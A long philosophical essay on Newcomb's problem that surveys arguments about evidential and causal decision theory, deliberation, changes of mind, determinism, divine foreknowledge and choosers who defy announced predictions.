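In the 2026 essay *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern finds a further gap in Glymour and Meek's argument. Two causally unconnected events can still be evidence about each other for someone who is unsure of their chances. Suppose one of two meteorologists is right about the chances of both rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai. Jim puts each chance at 0.8, and Kim puts each at 0.4. Rain in New Orleans is a reason to trust Jim, and therefore to expect bad air in Shanghai. Likewise, a chooser's intervention might be evidence about the predictor's forecast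 if the chooser is unsure how likely they were to choose each way.

Stern closes the gap by requiring that people who are genuinely choosing know the chance that they will choose each option. For some stranger cases, where the chooser knows in advance about an effect of the choice, Stern considers the stronger requirement that every option be equally likely. That would exclude Ana, whose distrust of reasoning that leaves people poorer makes her much more likely to take one box. Even the weaker requirement is hard to meet for someone who doesn't yet know which argument will persuade them. Stern accepts that these conditions may be too demanding. If they are, Stern would count that as the start of an argument against causal decision theory's advice.

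### Knowing one's own motives

The philosopher Ellery Eells tried to remove the correlation without supposing that a choice escapes its causes. Eells held that whatever causes a rational person's act must work through their beliefs and desires. People who know what those are have already taken account of the cause, so the act tells them nothing more about it. Eells called this self-knowledge a *metatickle*, after the twinge in the tickle defence. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in symbols. *C* is the common cause, *T* is the description of the person's beliefs and desires, and *A* is the act:

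1. P(*A* | *T* and *C*) = P(*A* | *T* and not-*C*), because *C* affects the act only through *T*.
2. A person who is certain of *T* can drop it, which leaves P(*A* | *C*) = P(*A* | not-*C*).
3. Independence runs both ways, so P(*C* | *A*) = P(*C* | not-*A*).

If the act is evidence about the box only because it is evidence about *C*, it is no longer evidence about the box. An evidential decision theorist should then take both boxes. Gallow reports that Bermúdez uses a similar argument to deny that the two theories disagree in realistic cases, since choosers can usually learn any readily available information about the forecast before they act.

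Step 1 is the weak point. Khan notes that Eells assumed that the common cause does not affect which decision rule a person follows, because he thought that whatever made the person rational would have far more influence. But one-boxers and two-boxers follow different decision rules, and the predictor may be able to detect the difference.

Eells also didn't explain how people come to know their own beliefs and desires so fully. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, looks for an explanation in deliberation, following a suggestion Jeffrey made while he still accepted two-boxing. Jeffrey suggested that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation. An act that is evidence about the box when they start deliberating may no longer be evidence by the time they finish.

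Skyrms had already shown that this is harder than it sounds. As with Jeffrey's urn, the evidential formula favours one-boxing only while the gap between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing exceeds 0.001. Skyrms supposed that the gap shrinks to nothing as the chooser becomes certain of either act. An undecided evidential decision theorist sees a large gap and so leans towards one box. The gap shrinks as they become surer, and when it reaches 0.001 the two acts look equally good, so the chooser stops there. If they leaned any further, two-boxing would look better and they would lean back. They end up nearly certain of taking one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only someone who starts almost sure of taking both boxes ends up certain of doing so.

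Constrained updating leads to the same trap. With the 99 percent record, an evidential decision theorist who begins undecided stops updating at about 98.999 percent confidence that they will one-box. By then they are so sure the opaque box is full that they would still believe it if they took both boxes.

### Huttegger's model

Huttegger questions whether a chooser should stop deliberating just because the two acts look equally good. The chooser may have more to learn about themselves as long as the act is still evidence about the box. In Huttegger's model, this evidence therefore weakens throughout deliberation, however confident the chooser is of either act, and does not return once it is gone.

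Suppose a chooser begins with the 99 percent record. One-boxing looks far better, so they lean towards it while the gap narrows. When the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing starts to look better, so they lean towards that instead and eventually become certain of taking both boxes. Huttegger shows that this happens from almost any starting point, as long as only these two tendencies affect the process.

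In the simplest version, where the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, the chooser switches to taking both boxes once they think it no more than 50.05 percent likely to be right about them. This is the threshold from the original expected-value calculation, so the model gives evidential decision theorists no reason to take both boxes while they trust the record. It describes how someone might come to think that a predictor who is right about 99 people in 100 is little better than chance at predicting them.

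Huttegger does not claim that deliberation always has this effect. It may repeat itself without producing information. The chooser may also believe that the predictor knows more than they do about how they make decisions. In that case, part of the gap may remain after the chooser has learned everything they can about their own beliefs and desires, and if what remains is large enough, they will take one box.

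David Lewis made a related objection to Eells. He accepted that a fully rational person with complete self-knowledge could not face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the best versions of evidential and causal decision theory, and that the causal theory also makes heavy demands on its users.

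Huttegger thinks that if choosers still regard their act as evidence about the box after deliberating, this is a sign that something has gone wrong with them. Huttegger says people act with *integrity* if their choice depends only on their beliefs, their desires and the decision rule they think correct. Choosers who still regard their act as evidence believe that hidden factors also influence them.

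### A predictor who has allowed for deliberation

The obvious reply to Eells and Huttegger is that a good predictor has already allowed for this thinking. Stern mentions a predictor who considers both a person's inclination and whether they will act on it, so a chooser who knows their own inclination doesn't know everything the prediction was based on. Bas van Fraassen suggested a similar case, in which the predictor foresees both the decision and whether the person succeeds in carrying it out. Stern reports that Eells and Joyce answered that van Fraassen's chooser has no real decision to make. That answer has some force where people may decide to take one box and find themselves taking two, because their decisions don't fully control what they do.

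But a predictor does not need such slips. It could foresee the whole course of deliberation in Huttegger's model, including the point at which the chooser changes their mind, and leave the box empty because they will end up taking both. In the simplest version, this chooser finishes deliberating with the belief that they have an even chance of finding the million, but they will find the box empty. Huttegger treats those even odds as a by-product of a simplifying assumption and describes another version, in which the chooser ends up correctly certain that the box is empty whatever they do.

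A chooser who has thought the problem through may still be wrong about what one-boxing would have indicated. Suppose that 1,000 people deliberate until they all favour two-boxing, and that 990 then take both boxes while ten take only the opaque box. If the ten find it empty, as the other 990 do, then choosers at that point already know everything the predictor relied on, and their final act gives no further evidence about the prediction. If most of the ten find the million, the predictor foresaw something that none of them had discovered by deliberating, and the record does apply to them. Nozick gives the predictor's success only by final choice, so a chooser cannot tell from it which of these cases they are in.

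## Whether the chooser can still make the prediction false

Whatever the record is worth as evidence, the chooser is still standing in front of two boxes and can reach for either. Many people feel that this alone rules out a reliable predictor. Their argument is short:

1. After the prediction, the chooser can change their mind.
2. If the chooser can change their mind, the prediction can turn out false.
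3. So the predictor is not reliable.

If the predictor can err, both premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a prediction that can be false need not be false often. Any driver on a two-lane road can steer into oncoming traffic, and everyone who uses such a road risks their life on the prediction that the drivers they meet won't. That prediction would nearly always be right even if every driver had free will in the strongest sense. Reliability depends on how often predictions come true, and an ability that people seldom use has little effect on that.

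A defender of the argument has to add that many choosers *will* change their minds and that the predictor will fail to foresee it. This may be true, but it is a claim about how people behave and what a predictor can detect, and it doesn't follow from people's freedom to reconsider.

### How much changes of mind matter

Suppose a predictor begins with what each chooser intends at the time of the examination and then tries to work out who will abandon that intention. Let *r* be the share of choosers who end up doing the opposite of what they first intended, and *f* the share of those reversals that the predictor foresees. Let *g* be the share of the remaining choosers whom the predictor wrongly expects to reverse. The errors are the missed reversals, *r*(1 − *f*), and the false alarms, (1 − *r*)*g*, so

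accuracy = 1 − *r*(1 − *f*) − (1 − *r*)*g*.

| Choosers who reverse (*r*) | Reversals foreseen (*f*) | False alarms among the rest (*g*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

If one chooser in five reverses, a predictor who foresees 90 percent of the reversals is right 98 percent of the time, and one who foresees none is right 80 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent without false alarms, the predictor would have to foresee 95 percent of the reversals. In the third row, false alarms lower accuracy by four percentage points and missed reversals by only two, because most choosers are steady.

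Only the final choice counts, so someone who wavers but returns to their first intention has not reversed. Giving people an hour with pencil and paper probably raises *r*, but it lowers the predictor's accuracy only if the predictor misses some of the extra reversals.

A chooser can also change their mind without making the prediction false. Suppose that 200 people first intend to take one box, but the dominance argument persuades them to take both, and the predictor foresees 180 of these reversals. The 20 people whose reversals it missed make the prediction false and leave with $1,001,000 each. The other 180 reconsidered just as freely, but doing so made the prediction true, and they leave with $1,000 each.

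### Intending one thing and doing another

Someone who hopes to be one of the twenty may want to plan for it. In *The Newcomb Problem* (2004), Simon Burgess describes the two stages such a plan would have to span. The first lasts until the predictor has all the information it will use. If it relies on a brain scan, that is at least until the scan is over. During this stage the chooser can still influence the prediction, and Burgess advises them to commit to taking one box. In the second stage they can no longer influence it, and Burgess thinks the evidence then supports taking both.

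A person who accepts all of this from the start must commit themselves on Monday to an act that they expect to have good reason not to perform on Wednesday. Burgess, in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), compares this with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If they qualify, the money will arrive in the morning, and they may then decide not to drink the toxin.

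In both puzzles, a person has a reason to intend something without having a corresponding reason to do it. Kavka thought a rational person would know they weren't going to drink the toxin, and so could not intend to. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He thought that someone whose life goes best by sincerely forming the intention should treat it as binding and drink.

Kavka's billionaire pays for the intention itself and doesn't try to predict what happens to it afterwards, so *f* is zero in the formula. The billionaire is still hard to cheat, because a person who plans to pour the toxin away once the money arrives does not intend to drink it. To collect the million without falling ill, they must sincerely intend to drink and later change their mind without having planned to.

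The same is true of a Newcomb predictor who reads only present intentions. Mackie's ideal player, who arrives as a one-boxer and switches at the last minute, beats this predictor only if the switch was unplanned. A player who planned the switch intended to take both boxes from the start, and the predictor only has to detect that intention. A predictor who also foresees sincere changes of mind is even harder to beat.

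### Whether a rational person would switch

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, go further and argue that a rational person's final choice is tied to what the predictor saw. They imagine a game show on which an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and then predicts their choices, with 99 percent success. If her success is no accident, they reason, each contestant must show signs of what they will eventually do, even if they can't see these signs themselves and change their minds several times after the interview. A rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions mostly fit together over time, so the same psychological make-up that Cassandra detects also produces the choice.

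They compare the whole process to a golf swing. Golfers have to follow through after hitting the ball, although the follow-through can't affect a ball already in the air. Suppose a golfer with a sore shoulder decides to stop swinging at the moment of impact, reasoning that the ball has by then been struck either well or badly, and that stopping spares the shoulder either way. This golfer will keep hitting bad shots, because nobody can swing properly up to the ball while preparing to stop there.

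Viger and colleagues apply this to a contestant who talks herself into one-boxing, concludes that Cassandra must have believed it too, and then takes both boxes. They expect this habit of second-guessing to show signs as well, so that Cassandra foresees the switch and leaves the box empty. But if a contestant falls sick after the interview and a friend replaces her, they advise the friend to take both boxes, because Cassandra never predicted the friend's choice.

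Their account also has to cover people who find a good reason to switch. Suppose Nadia sincerely tells Cassandra that she will take one box, because she believes a trapdoor will empty it if she touches the other. A technician then shows her that there is no trapdoor. No other argument for one-boxing has ever convinced her, so she decides to take both. Viger and colleagues hold that a committed one-boxer who switched at the last instant would be irrational, because the choice would conflict with her psychological history. That may be right about someone who switches for no reason. But they also think rational people revise their beliefs to fit new evidence, as Nadia does, and it would be stranger if she left $1,000 behind because of a trapdoor she no longer believed in.

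Coherence therefore connects Nadia's choice to her earlier self but doesn't require the two to agree. Cassandra could foresee the switch if she knew about the technician. Otherwise, Nadia will reason well, make the prediction false, and go home with $1,001,000.

The golf comparison has the same limitation. The *plan* to stop ruins the injured golfer's shot. A golfer who feels a muscle tear just after impact should let go of the club, and the ball will fly just as far.

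Viger and colleagues adapt Wolfgang Spohn's 2012 defence of one-boxing, which treats the decision as already made by the time of the interview. Spohn admitted that it sounds strange to say someone has decided a question they have never considered. Viger and colleagues treat the decision as a long process, which sounds less strange but also gives people like Nadia time to learn something. To predict their choices correctly, a predictor has to foresee what they will learn.

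### Two arguments about power

In the limit case, nobody ever makes the prediction false, whether or not they learn something backstage. Terence Horgan asked what the chooser then has the power to do, and gave an argument for each side. thiagovscoelho quotes both arguments.

The argument for two-boxing is that the closed box either contains the million or is empty, and taking both boxes is better in either case. If the million is there, the chooser can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the closed one. If it isn't, they can get $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only the closed one. They don't know which case they are in, but they don't need to know this to see that taking both gets them more.

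The argument for one-boxing begins with the chooser's knowledge that they will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000. They know this without any information about which they will do. Horgan's one-boxer concludes that they lack the power to make the prediction false. They can still take either one box or both, so they have the power to take both and get $1,000 or to take one and get $1,000,000, and the second is plainly better.

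The one-boxing and two-boxing arguments both allow that the chooser can take either one box or both. They differ over what stays the same when we imagine the other choice: for Horgan's two-boxer it is the contents of the box, and for his one-boxer it is the match between choice and prediction. Someone could therefore accept the one-boxing argument, agree that nobody can falsify an infallible prediction, and still believe that they can take whichever boxes they like.

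Knowing that something won't happen does not usually show that a person lacks the power to do it. An accountant may know that she won't throw her laptop into the canal on the way to work, though nothing would stop her. But her knowledge depends on evidence about how she will act, while Horgan's chooser knows about the match without any such evidence. Horgan calls this *act-independent knowledge*. The accountant can explain what she knows by her own reluctance, but the chooser can't explain the match that way, which is a better reason to think that the match is not up to them. But the contents of the box aren't up to them either, so the two-boxer has an equally good reason for holding the contents fixed.

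thiagovscoelho denies that a deliberating person could have such knowledge, but a player who understood how Schmidt's dwarfs worked would have it. The post also asserts that in real life people can always fool a predictor with some "preliminary feinting". That amounts to saying that *f* is always low for people who feint, and the post offers no evidence for it.

Craig reports a different objection from Ellery Eells. Eells thought Horgan could be certain of the match only by assuming that the contents would have been different if the chooser had acted differently, which two-boxers deny. Horgan answered that he was describing what the certainty rests on, not what would have happened in other circumstances. This is a fair answer, but it also shows that the certainty settles little. Horgan eventually called the dispute a "hopeless stalemate".

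Horgan tried to illustrate the one-boxer's idea of power with a hungry prisoner who is due to die the next day. The open box holds a delicious meal. If the infallible predictor foresaw one-boxing, the closed box holds a note that will set the prisoner free. Otherwise it is empty. Horgan suspected that most two-boxers would reluctantly leave the meal, feeling that they controlled their own fate. thiagovscoelho thinks leaving it would be irrational. Many two-boxers probably would leave it, but fear of death might make anyone do that, whatever powers they really had.

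### Doing otherwise when the past fixes the act

Suppose the predictor is infallible because earlier events and the laws of nature together determine what everyone does. Ana takes one box and finds the million. Saying that she could have taken both seems to require that something else would also have been different. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) discusses the philosopher Cian Dorr's question about someone who did not blink a moment ago. If determinism is true and they had blinked, would the past have been different, or would the laws? Both answers sound peculiar.

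David Lewis held that the laws would have been different. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out his account, on which the past would have been the same until just before the blink, when a "miracle", meaning a small violation of the actual laws, would have occurred. So if Ana had taken both boxes, the million would still have been there and the forecast would have been wrong. This is a claim about what the world would have been like if she had acted differently, not a claim that she can perform miracles. If the past would have been different instead, Ana's brain would have been in another state when the predictor examined it, and the predictor would have correctly forecast two-boxing.

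Kment uses bets to show that neither answer is a safe guide to action. One comes from Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory. In it, someone certain of determinism must either raise their arm or keep it down. Their payment depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that the arm stays down.

| | Past and laws guarantee "down" | They do not |
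|---|---|---|
| Raises arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Keeps arm down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Raising the arm pays $9 more in each column, and nobody can affect what the universe was like yesterday. So if Lewis is right about what would have happened, causal decision theory recommends raising it. But if someone raises their arm, the past did not guarantee "down", so they lose $1, whereas anyone who keeps it down wins $1. Two of the four payoffs never occur, as in the limit case of Newcomb's problem, though here the past takes the place of the predictor. Ahmed and Kment both think it is obvious that one should keep the arm down.

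Saying that the past would have been different gives the right answer to this bet. Kment then changes the bet to be about whether the laws, combined with the state the universe *actually* had yesterday, guarantee "down". The answer would again have been the same whatever the person did, so the theory again recommends raising the arm.

Kment proposes keeping fixed every fact that the decision doesn't affect, and judging each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. The resulting advice about Newcomb's problem depends on what the chooser believes. If they are certain that the past and the laws determine their act, they should take one box. If they are certain that they don't, they should take both, even if they are sure that the prediction is correct. If they are unsure, they should use an average of the two evaluations.

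The average can be worked out for a chooser who thinks determinism 50 percent likely, is evenly divided between the acts, and trusts the predictor to be right 99 percent of the time in either case. When they evaluate one-boxing, they set aside the possibility that the past rules it out, which has a probability of 25 percent. Of the remaining 75 percent, a third consists of cases where the past determines that they one-box. One-boxing is worth $990,000 if the act is determined and $500,000 if it is not, so its value is

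⅓ × 990,000 + ⅔ × 500,000, or about $663,000.

By the same method, two-boxing is worth ⅓ × 11,000 + ⅔ × 501,000, or about $338,000. Two-boxing is the better act for this chooser only if their confidence in determinism is below about 0.2 percent. In Stern's calculation about interventions, too, a small suspicion of being predictable was enough to favour one box.

Fusco defends a version of causal decision theory closer to its usual form and would still recommend taking both boxes. In one example, a traveller is choosing between two New Jersey towns, Hoboken and Secaucus. A predictor has used the true deterministic laws to work out where the traveller will go, and has left $10 in Hoboken or $15 in Secaucus accordingly. The traveller knows all this, and so knows that one of the trips is impossible, but not which.

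Fusco thinks the traveller can still choose rationally. As they decide on Secaucus, they become confident that the $15 is there and that Hoboken was the impossible trip. If they decide on Hoboken, they become confident of the reverse. In Fusco's words, "I can choose which option I (justifiedly!) believe it is." The traveller needn't settle whether the past or the laws would have been different if they had gone to the other town.

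Joyce took a stricter view in a 2016 reply to Ahmed, which Fusco describes. He argued that if some deterministic theory is true, one of a person's apparent options is impossible, so they are not really facing a decision. They can therefore ignore the possibility that the theory is true and choose as if it were false. Fusco thinks this is right on a "hard" construal of determinism. Joyce's argument brings back Mackie's worry and is no easier to act on. Even if a traveller has no real decision to make, they must still either get on the bus or stay where they are, and they don't know which of these is impossible.

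If determinism is true, Ana could not have taken both boxes given exactly the same past and laws. But people who say she could have might mean only that she would have taken both if the arguments had struck her differently, and determinism allows that. To make the prediction false, though, Ana would have to take both boxes *while the forecast stayed the same*. On Lewis's account, the forecast would have stayed the same if she had taken both. If the past would have been different instead, the forecast would have been different too. Kment takes no position on whether a determined act can be free.

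### The parallel with divine foreknowledge

Philosophers of religion have long discussed a similar puzzle about whether people are free if God knows in advance what they will do. Craig argues that fatalists confuse "will not" with "cannot". Let *F* be the statement that God foresaw Ana taking one box, and *A* the statement that she takes one box:

- It is impossible for *F* to be true and *A* false.
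- *F* is true.
- So *A* is true.

These premises imply that Ana will not take both boxes, but not that she *cannot*, because only the link between *F* and *A* is necessary, not *F* or *A* by itself. An infallible God rules out only the case where Ana does something other than what God foresaw. Craig does not count this as a restriction on freedom. He quotes James Cargile's remark that the player "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice".

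The fatalist can reply that God's belief is in the past and nobody can alter it. Dennis Ahern thought this left only two options, both unattractive: either people have some control over what God believed, or foreknowledge makes an otherwise free act unfree. Craig accepts a mild version of the first. Ana cannot *change* what God believed, but if she were going to take both boxes, God would have believed that instead.

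George Schlesinger argues against Craig's side that a friend who could see into the closed box would hope that the chooser takes both, since that brings an extra $1,000 whatever is inside. Craig answers that a friend who knew enough would have nothing to hope for. If the friend saw the million, they would know that the chooser was about to take one box, and that the million would not be there if the chooser had been going to take both.

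Craig's warning about "will not" and "cannot" applies to any infallible predictor, whether God or a psychologist. His answer to Ahern is harder to apply to a psychologist. On Craig's account, God knows the choice itself, so it makes some sense to say that what God knew depends on what Ana does. A psychologist knows only the state of Ana's brain on Monday, and what she did on Wednesday does not explain why her brain was in that state.

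### Whether the choice could count as a cause

In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) question whether it is so clear what causes what. They begin with Michael Dummett's example of a man who finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to go on saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. The envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, so the man would apparently save tuppence by keeping quiet, yet whenever he pays, there is no bill.

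A causal decision theorist will object that saying "Click!" can't cause someone to have posted a different letter yesterday. Price and Liu ask how the theorist knows this. If the theorist answers that causes never come after their effects, they ask why a rational person should respect that rule when ignoring it reliably leads to a better outcome. If the theorist answers that a cause is whatever it makes sense to use as a means, the theorist must first settle whether it makes sense to say "Click!", which is the question in dispute.

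Price and Liu offer two ways to describe such cases. One is to say that the choice causes the earlier prediction, so that causal decision theory itself recommends taking one box. The other is to keep the ordinary use of "cause" and accept that causal decision theory has exceptions. They regard the difference as one of terminology, and compare it to a disagreement about a fair coin that a reliable crystal ball shows landing tails. Some philosophers would say that the chance of heads is still a half but should be ignored, and others that the crystal ball shows the chance is not a half. Neither group would accept an even bet on heads, but Price and Liu think that two-boxers in effect accept such a bet.

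Their test is whether people who act in order to get a result actually get it more often. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers who leave the $1,000 in order to find a million do find it, but in Fisher's smoking gene case, people who give up smoking in order to avoid cancer get cancer as often as they would have anyway.

The comparison with "Click!" is weaker than it looks. Dummett stipulated that the man could find no ordinary explanation for his luck, whereas Newcomb's chooser has one. The predictor examined them, and whatever it found also led to their choice. Price and Liu can reply that an explanation doesn't make the method less effective. But if somebody pushed the chooser's hand towards both boxes at the last moment, the million would presumably still be there. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that taking one box put it there, unless only a *deliberate* choice counts as the cause.

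In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) defend the two-boxer's right to refuse the whole proposal, even in stories where someone has information from the future. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich, and two-boxers can ask in return why one-boxers aren't $1,000 *richer*. Because each side judges the other by a standard the other rejects, Bourne and Caddick Bourne think missing out may make a person look absurd without making them irrational.

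If Price and Liu are right that the choice can count as a cause, the chooser can, by taking one box, cause the predictor to have foreseen one-boxing. But this power would not help them prove the predictor wrong, because whichever choice they make, the predictor will probably have foreseen it. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time still gets about one chooser in a hundred wrong, but choosers have no way to arrange to be the exception.

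## Choosers who do the opposite of what is predicted

Choosers could make a forecast wrong if they knew what it was, by doing the opposite. Askell uses this possibility in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* to argue that if people are free to choose between their options, an observer won't always be able to predict what they do. This is meant to hold even if the observer knows everything about them and their situation, and even if they never randomise.

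### Bob and the prediction machine

Researchers have built a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99 percent accuracy. One of their subjects, Bob, is a rebel. If someone tells him he is at least 50 percent likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if they tell him the probability is lower, he does. The machine is 99 percent accurate about Bob too, as long as he doesn't see its forecasts. The researchers ask it what Bob will do if they show him the forecast.

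Whatever the machine answers, Bob will try to do something else. Askell traces the trouble to three assumptions:

1. *Prediction*: there is a process, *f*, that always accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
2. *Rebellion*: there is a process, *g*, that always does something other than what it has been told it will do.
3. *Co-implementation*: someone successfully runs *g* on the prediction that *f* makes about it.

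If someone runs the two together, the first assumption implies that Bob does what *f* predicted, and the second implies that he doesn't, so at least one of the three must be false.

People usually escape puzzles of this form by giving up Prediction or Rebellion. The halting problem in computer science counts against a version of Prediction, since no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. In the grandfather paradox, where a time traveller tries to kill their own grandfather, people tend to give up the counterpart of Rebellion and conclude that the traveller will somehow fail. Giving up Co-implementation would mean that something always spoils the experiment, perhaps because the machine breaks down every time. Askell finds no independent reason to expect that.

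In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes green when someone feeds it the prediction "red", and red when they feed it "green". Ismael points out that such a box could easily exist in a deterministic world, so defying a prediction doesn't require free will.

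That leaves Prediction. Ismael argues that it does not follow from determinism, because the laws fix the future only given the *total* state of the world. However many facts a predictor collects, something it has missed could still arrive and change the result, and nothing inside the world can establish that the collection is complete. This does not rule out a merely reliable predictor, because such surprises may be rare.

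Askell is inclined to accept that nobody can always predict people like Bob, but doubts that this should worry anyone much, because the prediction itself affects what people like Bob do.

### Four ways to respond to a forecast

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has to announce its forecast before the choice, the chooser has only four possible fixed rules for responding to it.

| Chooser's rule | Told "one box" | Told "both boxes" | Which announcement would be accurate? |
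|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Takes one | Takes one | "One box" |
| Always two-box | Takes both | Takes both | "Both boxes" |
| Conform | Takes one | Takes both | Either |
| Defy | Takes both | Takes one | Neither |

The predictor can always announce an accurate prediction unless the chooser would do the opposite of whatever it announces. Someone who cares only about money wouldn't do that. They would take both boxes whatever the announcement, so the predictor can safely announce "both boxes". When Bob hears that announcement, he takes only the closed box, finds it empty and gets nothing. Proving the predictor wrong must be worth more than $1,000 to him. Askell sees no fallacy in that if Bob enjoys being contrary. Bob isn't making the mistake Joyce warned against, which is treating the likelihood of an act as a reason to do it.

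Bob's rule also makes him easy to control. Anyone who wants him to take one box only has to tell him that he will take both. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that predictors can steer people by choosing what to tell them. This also works on conformers, who do whatever they are told they will do. A perfect record with them would therefore be poor evidence that the predictor could foresee anything.

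### Announcing a probability

To avoid being contradicted, a predictor might announce a probability instead of an act. Let *p* be the announced probability that the chooser will take one box, and *g*(*p*) the actual probability once the chooser has heard the announcement. The announcement is accurate if *g*(*p*) = *p*, in which case *p* is called a *fixed point* of *g*.

If *g* is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, there is always at least one announced probability *p* that equals the actual probability *g*(*p*). The actual probability can't be lower than the announced one at *p* = 0 or higher than it at *p* = 1, so the two must be equal somewhere from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1. If the chooser becomes less likely to do something the more strongly it is predicted, so that *g*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, they are equal at 0.5.

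Bob's rule does have a jump. His probability of one-boxing is 1 for any announcement below 0.5 and 0 for any other, so it never equals the announced number. If Bob were slightly less decisive, so that his probability fell steadily from 1 to 0 as the announcement rose from 0.49 to 0.51, an announcement of 0.5 would be accurate. But that would be little use to Newcomb's predictor, who must either fill the box or leave it empty, and would be right about such a chooser only half the time.

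There can also be several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, announcements of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate, but the bank would fare very differently depending on which one the newspaper published.

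They also prove that rewarding accuracy doesn't always produce accurate announcements. Suppose a chooser's probability of one-boxing is 0.3 plus half the announced probability. The only accurate announcement is then 0.6. A common scoring method penalises forecasters by the square of the difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. Announcing 0.6 brings an average penalty of 0.24. Announcing 1 is inaccurate, since the true probability is then 0.8, but it brings an average penalty of only 0.20 because it makes the chooser more predictable.

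Some announcements avoid the problem by being conditional. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever forecasters put the probability of many Covid-19 cases above one half. If there are always many cases without distancing and never many with it, no single probability is accurate, but forecasters can correctly announce what will happen in each case. The corresponding forecast about Bob is that he will take both boxes if told "one box" and one box if told "both boxes". The researchers can be sure of this forecast, and of his choice once they know which announcement he heard.

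### Why the box is closed

In Newcomb's problem, the chooser hears no announcement and cannot see into the closed box. Someone with Bob's temperament would have nothing to defy.

Donald MacKay, who wrote about brain science and free will, thought human freedom depended on the difference between offering a forecast and keeping it secret. In his example, someone is choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast, and a super-observer knows the complete state of their brain. MacKay argued in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* that the observer could not offer them an infallible prediction, because reading it would change the brain state it was based on. Each correction for that change would itself need correcting, so the corrections would never end. But if the brain is deterministic, an observer who kept quiet could predict the choice perfectly. MacKay held that the chooser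 is still responsible, because they have the power to falsify the prediction and lack only the opportunity.

He was too quick to say that the observer's allowances for the forecast's effects never end. Someone who will have porridge whatever they are told can read the forecast "porridge" without making it false, and a conformer, who does what is predicted, will make it true. As the fixed points show, some forecasts remain accurate after the observer has allowed for their effects. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) bases the claim on what he calls *unconditional assent*. Anyone who accepts the astronomers' data and theory is committed to their date for the next eclipse. MacKay denies that a forecast of someone's choice commits the chooser in the same way. That is more plausible, at least for people who would respond to the forecast by reconsidering. But it concerns what choosers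 must believe, so it doesn't count against a predictor who stays silent.

Bob's case shows that no predictor can be right about every possible chooser if it also lets each of them learn the forecast in time to act on it. The argument still allows a predictor who is right about everybody, including Bob, and keeps the forecasts hidden. Suppose the machine prints "one box" whenever it can find no accurate forecast. A second observer who knows this, and tells nobody, can correctly predict that Bob will read the printed forecast and take both boxes. Bob's case therefore doesn't support Takács's much stronger conclusion that an omniscient predictor cannot exist at all.

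### Working out the forecast unaided

Keeping the prediction secret may not be enough if the chooser can calculate it. The philosopher Michael Scriven built a proof on this possibility in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He calls people *contrapredictive* if they care more about falsifying a prediction than about anything else in the choice. Suppose such a person has all the predictor's information and enough computing power to draw every conclusion from it before choosing. If the information implied that they would take one box, they would work this out and take both, so the information would have implied something false. Scriven concludes that the information must either contain a falsehood or imply no prediction.

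Scriven means this to be a worse problem for the predictor than having to hide a forecast: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He accepts that something may well determine the choice, and that an observer could explain it afterwards, but he rejects the idea that determinism makes everything predictable in principle.

Scriven considers the objection that anyone can predict that these choosers will do the opposite of what the predictor says. He answers that this prediction is nearly worthless when there are many options, because "not that one" leaves all the others. With only two options, however, it identifies the act exactly. His better answer is that the predictor has no forecast, so nobody can predict the choice by reversing it.

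In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis (who later defended two-boxing) and Richardson found a hidden premise in Scriven's proof. Scriven had assumed that the predictor and the chooser could both finish their calculations. But the predictor must follow the chooser's calculation to predict the choice, and the chooser must follow the predictor's calculation to work out the prediction.

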